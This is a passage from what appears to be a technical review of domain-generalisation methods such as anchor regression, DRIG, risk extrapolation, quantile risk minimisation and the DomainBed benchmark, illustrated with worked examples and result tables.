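where domain 0 is the one with the least disturbance. For the two laboratories, this is $2(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$, the same expression as before, so again $b = 2/(3+\gamma)$. The predictor for a given $\gamma$ is now the best one for the worst case if the noise can rise to $1 + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 5$, its risk at $v = 20$ is 2.38, compared with 3.92 for worst-case training and 5.50 for average-risk training.

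The general theorem replaces the bound on squared shifts with a bound on the average squared disturbance, which includes changes in mean and variance together. If the domains differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression are the same.

*Causality-oriented robustness* tests DRIG on measurements from single cells, where the task is to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten smaller domains of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on a different one of the ten genes. The test data came from 50 further domains with interventions on other genes. As $\gamma$ increased, DRIG's highest error over the 50 domains fell, then levelled off once $\gamma$ passed about 5. Anchor regression generally had a higher worst-case error, and Group DRO did worse than both. The 50 test domains were those in which least squares on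 undisturbed cells had done worst, so the comparison with anchor regression is fairer than the one with least squares, which is biased in DRIG's favour.

The paper also reports a small hospital test, with 784 patients from four US regions for training and 67 from Boston for testing. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, while anchor regression and Group DRO did not. However, 67 patients are too few to support firm conclusions.

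### Other causal regularisers

DRIG's main guarantee assumes that one domain has less disturbance than the others in every respect. This assumption fails if, for example, one hospital has the noisier laboratory ($v = 3$ against 1) and the other has more varied exposure (a variance of 3 against 1). The risk in the first hospital minus the risk in the second is then $2b^2 - 2(1-a-b)^2$ for weights $a$ and $b$. This difference has no minimum, so a large enough penalty on it would make the weights grow without limit.

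Berarducci and colleagues solve this for two domains by finding the directions in which the difference curves downwards and reversing its sign there. They then minimise the average risk plus $\gamma/2$ times this corrected difference. They prove that this sum equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments (average squares and products of the variables) stay within a bound that grows with $\gamma$. The method requires finite second moments but no causal model. However, this set of distributions may not match the shifts that actually occur, and causal knowledge is one way to judge whether it does.

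The term "causal regularisation" also has an older meaning. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) considered a single domain where hidden variables affect both the inputs and the label. Under strong assumptions, these variables distort the fitted weights in the same way as sampling noise, so the usual penalties on large weights can bring them closer to the causal weights even with unlimited data. Ordinary cross-validation cannot set the strength of the penalty, because the held-out data contain the same distortion. Janzing instead estimates the distortion from the direction of the fitted weights, and asks readers not to quote the result without its assumptions.

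### Rare shifts

Anchor regression uses a single $\gamma$ for all directions. Suppose domains with 90% of the data shift one input by 1 or $-1$, and the remaining domains shift a second input by 3 or $-3$. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs. To cover the rare shift, whose square is 9, we need $\gamma = 10$. But this also guards against squared shifts of 9 in the first input, though they never exceeded 1 in training, which lowers accuracy in the common domains.

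*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives this example and proposes a penalty that averages $\mu_e^2$ over only the worst share $\alpha$ of the data, with whole domains ranked by their squared mean error. With $\alpha = 0.1$, setting $\gamma$ to 1 is enough to cover every shift in the training data. The variance part of the risk remains an ordinary average, so a domain doesn't gain weight merely because its labels are noisy, as it can in Group DRO. When the shifts are spread evenly around an ellipse, as normally distributed shifts are, the new penalty gives the same predictor as the old one with a larger $\gamma$, but with less precise estimates of the weights.

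Small domains limit all these penalties. The mean error over a domain's $n_e$ sampled examples includes sampling noise, which adds $\sigma_e^2/n_e$ to the expected square of that mean. Londschien shows that, with domains of equal size, this noise keeps the effective $\gamma$ at or below $n_e$, however large a $\gamma$ we choose.

### Non-linear models

We can replace the linear predictor in the anchor-regression formula with a neural network or a set of decision trees, but the theorem then no longer applies. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, which Londschien and colleagues regard as a cautious way to handle a shift. This keeps predictions from becoming extreme, but it does not guarantee a low worst-case risk.

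Londschien tested the rare-shift method by predicting the cost of taxi rides in New York with a linear model, decision trees and a small neural network. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as domains. The test data were about 200,000 trips from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people travelled. For all three models, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and left the overall average error about the same.

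In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove what they believe is the first guarantee of this kind for non-linear models and shifts of limited strength. Their method relies on recent results about when one can recover the underlying variables from the observed inputs, so the guarantee depends on that recovery as well as on the size of the shift.

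*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) finds the usual trade-off in a non-linear simulation. A cause determines the label through a curved function, the label has an effect, and each input mixes the cause with the effect. The researchers changed the effect in three ways at test time, for example by reversing its sign. After each change, a small neural network had a lower error with every positive penalty weight tested than with average-risk training. When nothing changed, every positive weight gave a higher error than average-risk training.

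### Directions that the training domains do not show

A larger $\gamma$ guards against larger shifts, but only in the directions seen in training. If the training domains differ only in their laboratories, no value of $\gamma$ protects the predictor against a change in how exposure arises.

Take the earlier example in which unrecorded poverty raises both exposure and illness, and predict the illness from exposure alone as $bX_1$. In training, the risk is $(b - 1.5)^2 + 1.75$, and the data do not reveal the true effect of exposure, $\theta$. Now suppose that a new factory adds to everyone's exposure, with a squared shift of up to $\kappa$. Each added unit changes the illness by $\theta$ and the prediction by $b$, so the risk rises by up to $\kappa(\theta - b)^2$. If all we know is that $\theta$ lies between $-2$ and 2, the worst-case risk is

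$$(b - 1.5)^2 + 1.75 + \kappa\,(2 + |b|)^2$$

The best slope falls from 1.5 at $\kappa = 0$ to 0.8 at $\kappa = 0.25$, and is zero from $\kappa = 0.75$ onwards. At $\kappa = 1$, the worst-case risk is 8 for a predictor that ignores exposure and 14 for the least-squares predictor. Anchor regression would also keep the slope of 1.5, because there is no shift in exposure for its penalty to act on.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* proves the general version for linear models. The robust risk (the worst-case risk over the allowed shifts) depends on causal weights that the training data may determine only in part. The paper therefore takes the maximum of this risk over all weights that fit the data. The result is the anchor-regression objective plus a term for the unseen directions, like the last one above. If the possible shifts in those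 directions are large, the best linear predictor gives the directions no weight, which the paper calls abstaining. Even this predictor's worst-case risk grows in proportion to $\kappa$, but in directions seen in training the best achievable risk levels off, as it does at 2 in the example with the shifted readings.

Abstaining is right only if we know almost nothing about the missing effect. In the example, the worst case is that a toxin makes people healthier. If we could rule this out and knew only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 2, the best slope for a large shift would approach 1, the middle of that range, instead of zero. Knowing the size and sign of an effect can therefore partly replace a missing training domain.

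The paper tested the theory on 28 prediction problems with single-cell data. Each problem was to predict a gene's activity from that of three others, after training on undisturbed cells and cells with an intervention on one of the three. When the test cells had an intervention on the same gene, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When some of the test cells had an intervention on a different gene, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new predictor did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. DRIG did better in the earlier experiment, which used data from the same published collection, but the training data there included an intervention on every gene in the model.

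## Can training aim at most domains instead of all?

Anchor regression and DRIG let us choose how large a shift to guard against. Another family of methods uses only a model's risk in each training domain and the spread of these risks.

### Risk extrapolation

In the cow example, worst-case training over two countries selected the background rule, which is wrong on 20% of pictures in one country and 10% in the other, over a shape classifier that is wrong on 25% in both. But if the background's reliability varies this much between two countries, it may be even lower in a third.

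Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, continue the trend by allowing negative weights. Weights of 2 on the first country and −1 on the second still sum to 1, and they give the background rule a risk of $2 \times 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.30$, which is its risk in a country where only 70% of cows stand on grass. The shape classifier's risk remains 0.25, which is now the lower of the two.

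The general objective, minimax risk extrapolation, takes the worst case over all weights that sum to 1 and are no lower than some limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R^e(f)$$

At $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, this is the Group DRO objective. Lower values extrapolate further, and can make the objective include domains that cannot exist. In the cow example, weights of 9 and −8 give a domain with no cows on grass, and more extreme weights would require a negative share of cows on grass.

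Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. This version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right)$$

In the running example, the minimax version finds the best predictor for a laboratory with noise $3 - 2\lambda_{\min}$. The table compares both versions with earlier methods:

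| Method | Weight on reading | Mean training risk | Risk at $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Worst-case training | 0.40 | 1.04 | 3.92 |
| Minimax extrapolation, $\lambda_{\min} = -1$ | 0.29 | 1.18 | 2.65 |
| Minimax extrapolation, $\lambda_{\min} = -5$ | 0.13 | 1.54 | 1.86 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 10$ | 0.37 | 1.07 | 3.55 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 100$ | 0.22 | 1.31 | 2.20 |
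| V-REx, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 0.12 | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| Causal predictor | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

No non-negative weighting of the domains could bring the weight on the reading below 0.40, so the limit in Proposition 2 of the IRM paper does not apply to extrapolation. The V-REx penalty, like the IRMv1 penalty, is proportional to $b^4$ here, so once $\beta$ is large, halving the weight on the reading again requires roughly an eightfold increase in $\beta$.

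Like IRMv1's penalty, the V-REx penalty nearly vanishes once a network has memorised the training data. Krueger and colleagues suggest applying the penalty when the network has learned useful features but has only just begun to overfit. They developed this rule by watching training runs on Colored MNIST, so it still needs testing on other datasets.

The IRM and V-REx penalties respond differently when only the distribution of inputs changes between domains. Suppose a model does badly on one kind of input, which is more common in some domains than in others. The relation between inputs and label is the same everywhere, so IRM has nothing to penalise, but the risks differ, so V-REx penalises the model. This can make a small model use more of its capacity on the difficult inputs. If the labels of those inputs are unpredictable, however, the model can equalise the risks only by predicting worse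 on other inputs.

Krueger and colleagues also tested risk extrapolation on simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Each robot observed its own state with added noise, plus noise-free copies of one or two of the state variables. The researchers multiplied these copies by 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 3 in the test domain, so their relationship to the true state changed. On two control tasks, with settings chosen on a third, risk extrapolation did better than both IRM and average-risk training. On standard photograph benchmarks, all three methods scored about the same.

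### Quantile risk

A worst-case objective can let one very unusual domain determine the whole model. Quantile risk minimisation, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, sets a share of domains aside. It assumes that domains come from a distribution $Q$ and solves

$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\left(R^e(f) \le t\right) \ge \alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, quantile risk minimisation looks for the predictor with the lowest threshold $t$ such that its risk is at most $t$ in 90% of domains. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it minimises the median risk across domains. At $\alpha = 1$, it minimises the worst risk, ignoring only domains with zero probability.

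In the running example, the risk of any predictor that uses the reading rises with the laboratory's noise. The 90% quantile of its risk is therefore its risk in the laboratory at the 90% quantile of noise. Suppose half of all laboratories have noise up to 1, 90% have noise up to 4, and 99% have noise up to 10:

| $\alpha$ | Noise at that quantile | Best weight on reading | Quantile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
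| 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Each of these predictors is also the minimax predictor for laboratories with noise up to the value shown. The user only has to specify the share of laboratories to cover, not the largest possible noise. The objective places no limit on the risk in the remaining laboratories. For example, the predictor for $\alpha = 0.9$ has a risk of 6.44 in a laboratory with $v = 50$.

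Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on the same equations, using 1,000 laboratories with randomly drawn noise. At each true quantile of risk, the predictor trained with the matching $\alpha$ had the lowest risk. With fewer laboratories, the estimated quantiles were less accurate.

### Estimating the quantile

In practice nobody knows $Q$, so we have to estimate the quantile from the risks in the training domains. In an invented example with five training domains, predictor A has risks of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5, while predictor B has a risk of 0.6 in all five.

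| Criterion | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | A |
| 80% quantile, raw | 0.30 | 0.60 | A |
| 80% quantile, smoothed | 1.04 | 0.60 | B |
| 80% quantile, Gaussian | 0.97 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.90 | 0.60 | B |
| Maximum | 1.50 | 0.60 | B |

The raw 80% quantile is the level that four of the five risks do not exceed, so it would still be 0.30 for A if the fifth risk were 100.

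Eastwood and colleagues usually smooth the risks first. They replace each one with a normal distribution centred on it, then average these distributions:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Phi\big((x - R^e(f))/h\big), \qquad h = \left(\frac{4}{3m}\right)^{1/5}\hat\sigma_f$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\hat\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the risks, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the amount of smoothing. The estimated quantile is the $x$ at which $\hat F(x) = \alpha$. Smoothing lets the estimate exceed the largest training risk, as risk extrapolation does.

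The Gaussian version is simpler. It treats the risks as draws from one normal distribution, with mean $\hat\mu_f$, and minimises

$$\hat\mu_f + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f$$

For A at $\alpha = 0.8$, this is $0.50 + 0.84 \times 0.56 = 0.97$. V-REx penalises the variance, whereas this version penalises the standard deviation. For a given predictor, the two penalties match if $\beta = m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\hat\sigma_f$, so the $\beta$ that matches a given $\alpha$ depends on the predictor.

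With so few domains, the method of estimating the quantile can matter more than $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, A is better by the raw quantile, but B is better by both of the other estimates. Eastwood and colleagues also use a second bandwidth, set by Silverman's rule, which depends on the spread of the middle half of the risks when that spread is small. For A, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.05. A's smoothed quantile then rises from 0.41 at $\alpha = 0.79$ to 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.80$, which reverses the choice between A and B.

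Methods that penalise spread can also reject a clear improvement. Let predictor C have a risk of 0.1 in one domain and 0.6 in the other four. C is never worse than B, but its Gaussian 80% quantile is 0.69, against 0.60 for B. V-REx also selects B once $\beta$ exceeds 12.5. Krueger and colleagues accept that their method may raise the risk in the easiest domains, because a low risk there can come from a spurious feature. If the low risk comes from an easier task instead, the model loses accuracy without any benefit.

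### The mean of the worst fraction

The mean of the worst fraction does not have this problem, because lowering a risk never increases the mean. It is usually called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a term from finance. At level $\alpha$, CVaR averages the risks in the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of domains, so the mean of the worst two out of five is CVaR at level 0.6. Level 0 gives the ordinary mean, and levels close to 1 give the maximum. Unlike the raw quantile, CVaR depends on how bad the worst domains are.

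CVaR is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. It equals the highest average risk we can get by reweighting the domains, if no domain may get more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its normal weight. At level 0.6 that limit is 2.5 times, so the two worst domains in the example each get a weight of one half.

All these weights are non-negative, so Proposition 2 applies. In the running example, CVaR training gives the reading a weight between 0.50 and 0.40 at every level, and can move from average-risk to worst-case training but not past it.

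### When a high alpha recovers the causal predictor

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ grows without limit, and so does the Gaussian version's penalty on any difference between the risks. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the predictor it selects then approaches the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks in all training domains, if one exists. The same holds for the smoothed version if its bandwidth is proportional to the standard deviation. The proof does not cover Silverman's rule, which can give a bandwidth of zero even when one domain's risk differs from the rest.

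This result comes from the way the estimate extends the tail. If no laboratory has noise above 3, the exact quantile risk at $\alpha = 1$ is the ordinary worst-case risk, and the best weight on the reading is 0.40. But the Gaussian version, given two training laboratories with noise 1 and 3, uses a weight of

$$b = \frac{2}{4 + \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}$$

This is 0.34 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.99$, and it tends to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The weight falls to 0.10 only when $\alpha$ is about $6 \times 10^{-30}$ below 1. At such values $\alpha$ acts as a penalty weight, and we can no longer read it as the probability of doing well in a new domain. For Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues searched values of $\alpha$ from $1 - e^{-100}$ to $1 - e^{-1000}$.

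A predictor with equal risk in every domain is the causal predictor only under further conditions. Eastwood and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of its causes plus noise, the model is linear and the loss is squared error. The noise must have the same variance in every domain, so that the causal predictor's risk is the same in each. The domains must also differ enough that no other linear predictor has equal risks at or below the causal predictor's level.

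Krueger and colleagues proved an earlier version that requires three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. If a predictor gives an input the wrong weight, the risk when that input is fixed at $x$ is a parabola in $x$. A parabola takes any given value at most twice, so the risk cannot be the same under all three interventions. Eastwood and colleagues require interventions only on inputs that are effects of the label. For the other inputs, enough ordinary variation in the data is sufficient.

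The requirement of equal noise is easy to violate. Suppose both laboratories have $v = 1$, but the noise in the illness has a variance of 2 in one region and 6 in the other. The causal predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ then has risks of 2 and 6, while $\hat Y = X_2$, which uses only the laboratory reading, has a risk of 1 in both. Equalising the risks therefore selects the spurious feature. The table shows which predictor it selects after other changes to the running example:

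| What differs between domains | Lowest-risk predictor with equal risks |
|---|---|
| Laboratory noise, with or without exposure | Exposure alone (causal) |
| Noise in the illness, with or without exposure | Reading alone |
| Exposure only | The same mixture that average-risk training finds |
| Laboratory noise and noise in the illness | Usually none |

(For the third row, Eastwood and colleagues give exposure alone or the reading alone, whichever has less noise. But a mixture has a lower risk. If both noises have variance 2, equal weights have a risk of 1, and either input alone has a risk of 2.)

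The reading is sometimes the better predictor to select. If the illness becomes even less predictable from exposure, the causal predictor's risk grows without limit, while the reading's risk stays at 1. Eastwood and colleagues see this as an advantage of equal risks for anyone who wants stable performance more than knowledge of causes. If the laboratories change instead, the reading predicts poorly, with a risk of 20 at $v = 20$.

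IRM can handle unequal noise, since it requires only that the expected label given the features stays the same across domains. Krueger and colleagues compared IRM with risk extrapolation on the linear regressions from the IRM paper. When the noise in the effects varied between domains, both methods recovered the true weights with squared errors below 0.01. When the noise in the label varied, the error on the non-causal weights in one task was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.1 for IRM. Subtracting the label's variance from each risk did not solve the problem, and it raised most of the previously tiny errors to around 1.

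### Results with many domains

Eastwood and colleagues tested their method on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs of 182 species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. With this many domains, they could report the whole distribution of risks over new cameras. The table gives the test loss, so lower is better:

| Method | Mean | Median camera | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
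|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

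At $\alpha = 0.99$, the loss on the worst camera was about a third lower than with average-risk training. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst training camera, but it did slightly worse than average-risk training on the worst new camera. $\alpha$ corresponded only loosely to the quantile it improved, since $\alpha = 0.90$ gave a better median than $\alpha = 0.50$.

Surprisingly, quantile training also improved the mean, which average-risk training is meant to minimise. Eastwood and colleagues point out that 48 cameras are a small sample and that the test cameras may be harder than the training ones. Another possible reason is that every quantile model started from a fully trained average-risk model and then trained further.

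The gain also depends on whether performance is measured by loss or accuracy. Average accuracy on the new cameras was 71.5% for average-risk training and 71.3% at $\alpha = 0.99$, though it reached 73.5% at $\alpha = 0.50$. A model can have a much lower loss without making fewer errors if it is less confident when it is wrong, and this probably explains much of the improvement in loss at $\alpha = 0.99$.

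The second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, asks for the biological activity of molecules. Its domains are groups of molecules with the same core structure, 44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing:

| Method | Mean | Median domain | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

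Here quantile training slightly raised the mean loss, as expected. It more than halved the worst loss but changed the 99% quantile only a little. The nearly 44,000 test domains have an average of 3.6 molecules each, so the worst loss may reflect one or two very confident mistakes. Average precision, the usual score for this dataset, was almost the same for both methods, at 27.3 and 27.4.

### One model for every level of caution

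All these methods fix the level of caution before training. But the engineer who trains a medical model may not know where doctors will use it, and a doctor in a familiar kind of hospital may want less caution than one in an unusual hospital. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) therefore train one model that takes the level of caution as a second input. The doctor sets this input when using the model, without retraining it.

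The model is a function $h(x, \lambda)$, and training aims for a low CVaR at level $\lambda$ when the model receives that same $\lambda$. In the running example, the ideal model predicts $X_1 + b(\lambda)(X_2 - X_1)$, with

$$b(\lambda) = \frac{2}{3 + 1/(1-\lambda)} \quad \text{for } \lambda \le 0.5$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the weight on the reading falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and it stays there for higher levels.

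Singh and colleagues considered letting users weight the domains freely, but chose CVaR because free weights are hard to interpret and users might overweight the easy domains.

One network has to serve every level, so an update that helps at one level can harm performance at another. At each step, the algorithm samples several levels, computes the gradient of the objective at each, and finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients. If this average is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the objective at all the sampled levels. This weighting is unnecessary for a sufficiently flexible model. Singh and colleagues prove that if such a model minimises the average objective over any spread of levels, it is optimal at every level in that spread.

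They judged each model by its *maximum regret*, here the largest gap at any level between its CVaR and that of the best model for that level. The first test used simulated domains. The slope between input and label was close to 1 in about half of them and close to −1 in the rest. The maximum regret was 0.87 for the adjustable model, 2.01 for a model trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average.

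The second test predicted bike rentals, with the data divided by season and year into eight domains:

| Training | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
| Average risk | 4.81 |
| Worst case | 0.66 |
| Adjustable model, all levels weighted equally | 0.72 |
| Adjustable model, with the new algorithm | 0.42 |

Worst-case training achieved most of the improvement over average-risk training without an adjustable model. The adjustable model did somewhat better only with the new algorithm. It also requires the user to choose a level, and a doctor may know no better than the engineer which level is right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and assume that the user can choose.

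### Few domains

Suppose the domains are independent draws from one source and we have a predictor that we did not fit to them. A new domain is then as likely as any of the $m$ we have seen to be the worst of all $m+1$. With five earlier domains, there is a one in six chance that the new risk exceeds all the earlier ones. We can therefore learn little from five domains about quantiles above 83%, unless we assume a shape for the tail. With 243 cameras, this limit rises to 99.6%, but estimates near it depend on only one or two cameras. If we train the predictor on the same domains, their risks will look lower than those of new ones.

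Smoothing supplies a tail, but the shape of that tail is an assumption. In Eastwood and colleagues' error bound, the error in the estimated risk shrinks with more examples per domain, while the error in $\alpha$ itself shrinks only with more domains. Recording more patients at the same three hospitals therefore doesn't make a claim about 90% of hospitals more reliable. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls the degree of caution, though its meaning is less precise.

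### Whether future domains come from the same source

Even a thousand training domains are not enough if new domains come from a different distribution. Eastwood and colleagues concede that domains are rarely independent draws. Hospitals, for instance, share suppliers and funders. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired $\alpha$, and using the model in all US hospitals. The assumption of independent draws would then be roughly true for existing US hospitals, but not for new ones or for hospitals abroad.

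Singh and colleagues object that assuming a distribution over domains brings back the ordinary assumption that training and future data come from the same distribution, applied to domains instead of individual examples. A hospital that changes its equipment after training is not a random draw from the old hospitals, and collecting more data from the old ones does not reduce the uncertainty about its new data.

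The objection is strongest against average-risk training, which treats all domains as one mixture. Minimising a quantile of risk across domains keeps them separate, so good results in many easy hospitals cannot offset failure in more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all hospitals. But both methods use the training domains to estimate how often each kind of hospital will occur.

Even with a perfect random sample, a quantile gives every hospital equal weight, however many patients it treats. If the 10% of hospitals that $\alpha = 0.9$ leaves out are the largest, they could treat half of all patients. Weighting each hospital by its number of patients would fix this, but small hospitals would then be the easiest to leave out.

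## What do benchmarks show, and how much depends on how settings are chosen?

Every method described so far has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1 or $\alpha$ in quantile risk minimisation. Most papers used their own data and their own way of choosing settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a testbed that runs every method on the same datasets, with the same networks and the same search for settings.

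### DomainBed

The 2020 version compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and each domain in Rotated MNIST has its digits turned by a different angle. The other five datasets have natural domains. In PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are image sources or styles, such as cartoons. In Terra Incognita, they are the camera locations of Beery and colleagues.

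For every dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain, and ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

In the DomainBed comparison, no method beat average-risk training by more than one percentage point on average. DomainBed's version of average-risk training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The DomainBed paper suggests that this may be due to a larger network, random changes to the training images (such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. The same improvements might help the other methods too, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers, but many of them had probably compared their methods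 with a weak baseline. *OoD Bench* (2022), a later benchmark, took DomainBed as a sign that the field might have overestimated its progress.

Eastwood and colleagues later tabulated average accuracy, in per cent, over the five natural datasets. CORAL, which gives the features the same mean and covariance in every domain, was the best of these four methods.

| Average-risk training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
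|---|---|---|---|
| 63.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 |

IRM and Group DRO seem to trail average-risk training mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet. In the 2020 results, they scored 35.7% and 33.7% on it, against 41.2% for average-risk training. On the other four natural datasets, the three methods' averages were within 0.7 points of each other.

### Three ways to choose the settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compared three rules:

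- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy there. It assumes that the new domain will resemble the training ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and averages over the choice of that domain. It assumes that all the domains come from a common source.
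- **Test-domain validation** picks the settings that do best on data from the hidden domain. A real user wouldn't have these data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They included it to see what the methods could reach, and limited it to 20 looks at the hidden domain.

The running example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose we have trained IRMv1 on the two laboratories with noise $v = 1$ and $v = 3$, and now have to choose $\lambda$. The table gives the risk on different validation data:

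| $\lambda$ | Training laboratories | New laboratory, $v = 2$ | New laboratory, $v = 6$ | New laboratory, $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.69 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

Choosing $\lambda$ with validation data from the training laboratories gives $\lambda = 0$, which is average-risk training. This always happens with enough data, because average-risk training already minimises the risk measured on the validation data. Using a separate laboratory for validation helps only if that laboratory is unusual. One with $v = 2$ also gives $\lambda = 0$, one with $v = 6$ gives 10, and one with $v = 20$ gives 1,000. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore amounts to guessing how large the shift will be.

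Colored MNIST shows the same problem with neural networks. The table gives accuracy in DomainBed, in per cent, when the hidden domain is the one in which the colour is wrong for 90% of images:

| Rule | Average-risk training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0 | 65.2 | 37.4 |

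A network that switches from colour to shape loses about ten points of accuracy in the two training domains, so it is not selected under training-domain validation. All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% under this rule. Holding out one training domain for validation doesn't help, because colour also predicts the label in that domain, and only one domain is left for training, while IRM needs at least two to compare.

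If the hidden domain is instead the one with 10% wrong colours, the training domains have 20% and 90%, so pooling them nearly cancels the colour cue. Average-risk training then scored 72.7% with training-domain validation but only 46.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation. A likely reason is that leave-one-domain-out validation trains each network on one of the two training domains and tests it on the other, where the colour rule it learned fails. Such networks would average about 15% accuracy in the domain left out, so the validation favours settings under which the network learns almost nothing and guesses.

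Choosing settings better would not make IRM the best method in general. With test-domain validation, where settings are chosen on the hidden domain, IRM averaged 69.2% over all seven datasets, slightly above the 68.9% of average-risk training. This lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets IRM was 1.8 points behind on average.

### Average against worst-domain accuracy

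*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracy at each of the four camera locations in Terra Incognita. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, had the best average, mainly because it did very well at one location:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst location |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 53.0 | 43.2 |
| IRM | 50.5 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.4 | 42.2 |
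| Mixup | 54.4 | 40.0 |
| CORAL | 52.8 | 44.4 |

These differences are unreliable. When the researchers ran average-risk training themselves, its average was 48.6% instead of 53.0%, and this 4.4-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) built datasets where the ranking depends even more on the measure. In one, the task is to tell living things from objects. The living things in the first domain come from one photo collection and the objects from another. The second domain swaps the collections, and the third is an ordinary collection that contains both living things and objects. A network that learns to recognise the collection will therefore be wrong when the pairing reverses.

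Their own method, TCRI, adds a second representation to IRM. The first should hold the stable features and the second everything else that helps in a particular domain. A penalty keeps the two independent of each other among examples with the same label. The table gives accuracy in each hidden domain:

| Method | First mixed domain | Second mixed domain | Ordinary domain | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
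| Group DRO | 37.6 | 50.9 | 84.2 | 57.6 | 37.6 |
| Average-risk training | 37.9 | 47.1 | 82.7 | 55.9 | 37.9 |
| V-REx | 38.1 | 43.5 | 80.0 | 53.9 | 38.1 |
| IRM | 41.3 | 46.2 | 68.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| TCRI (one version) | 49.6 | 50.4 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

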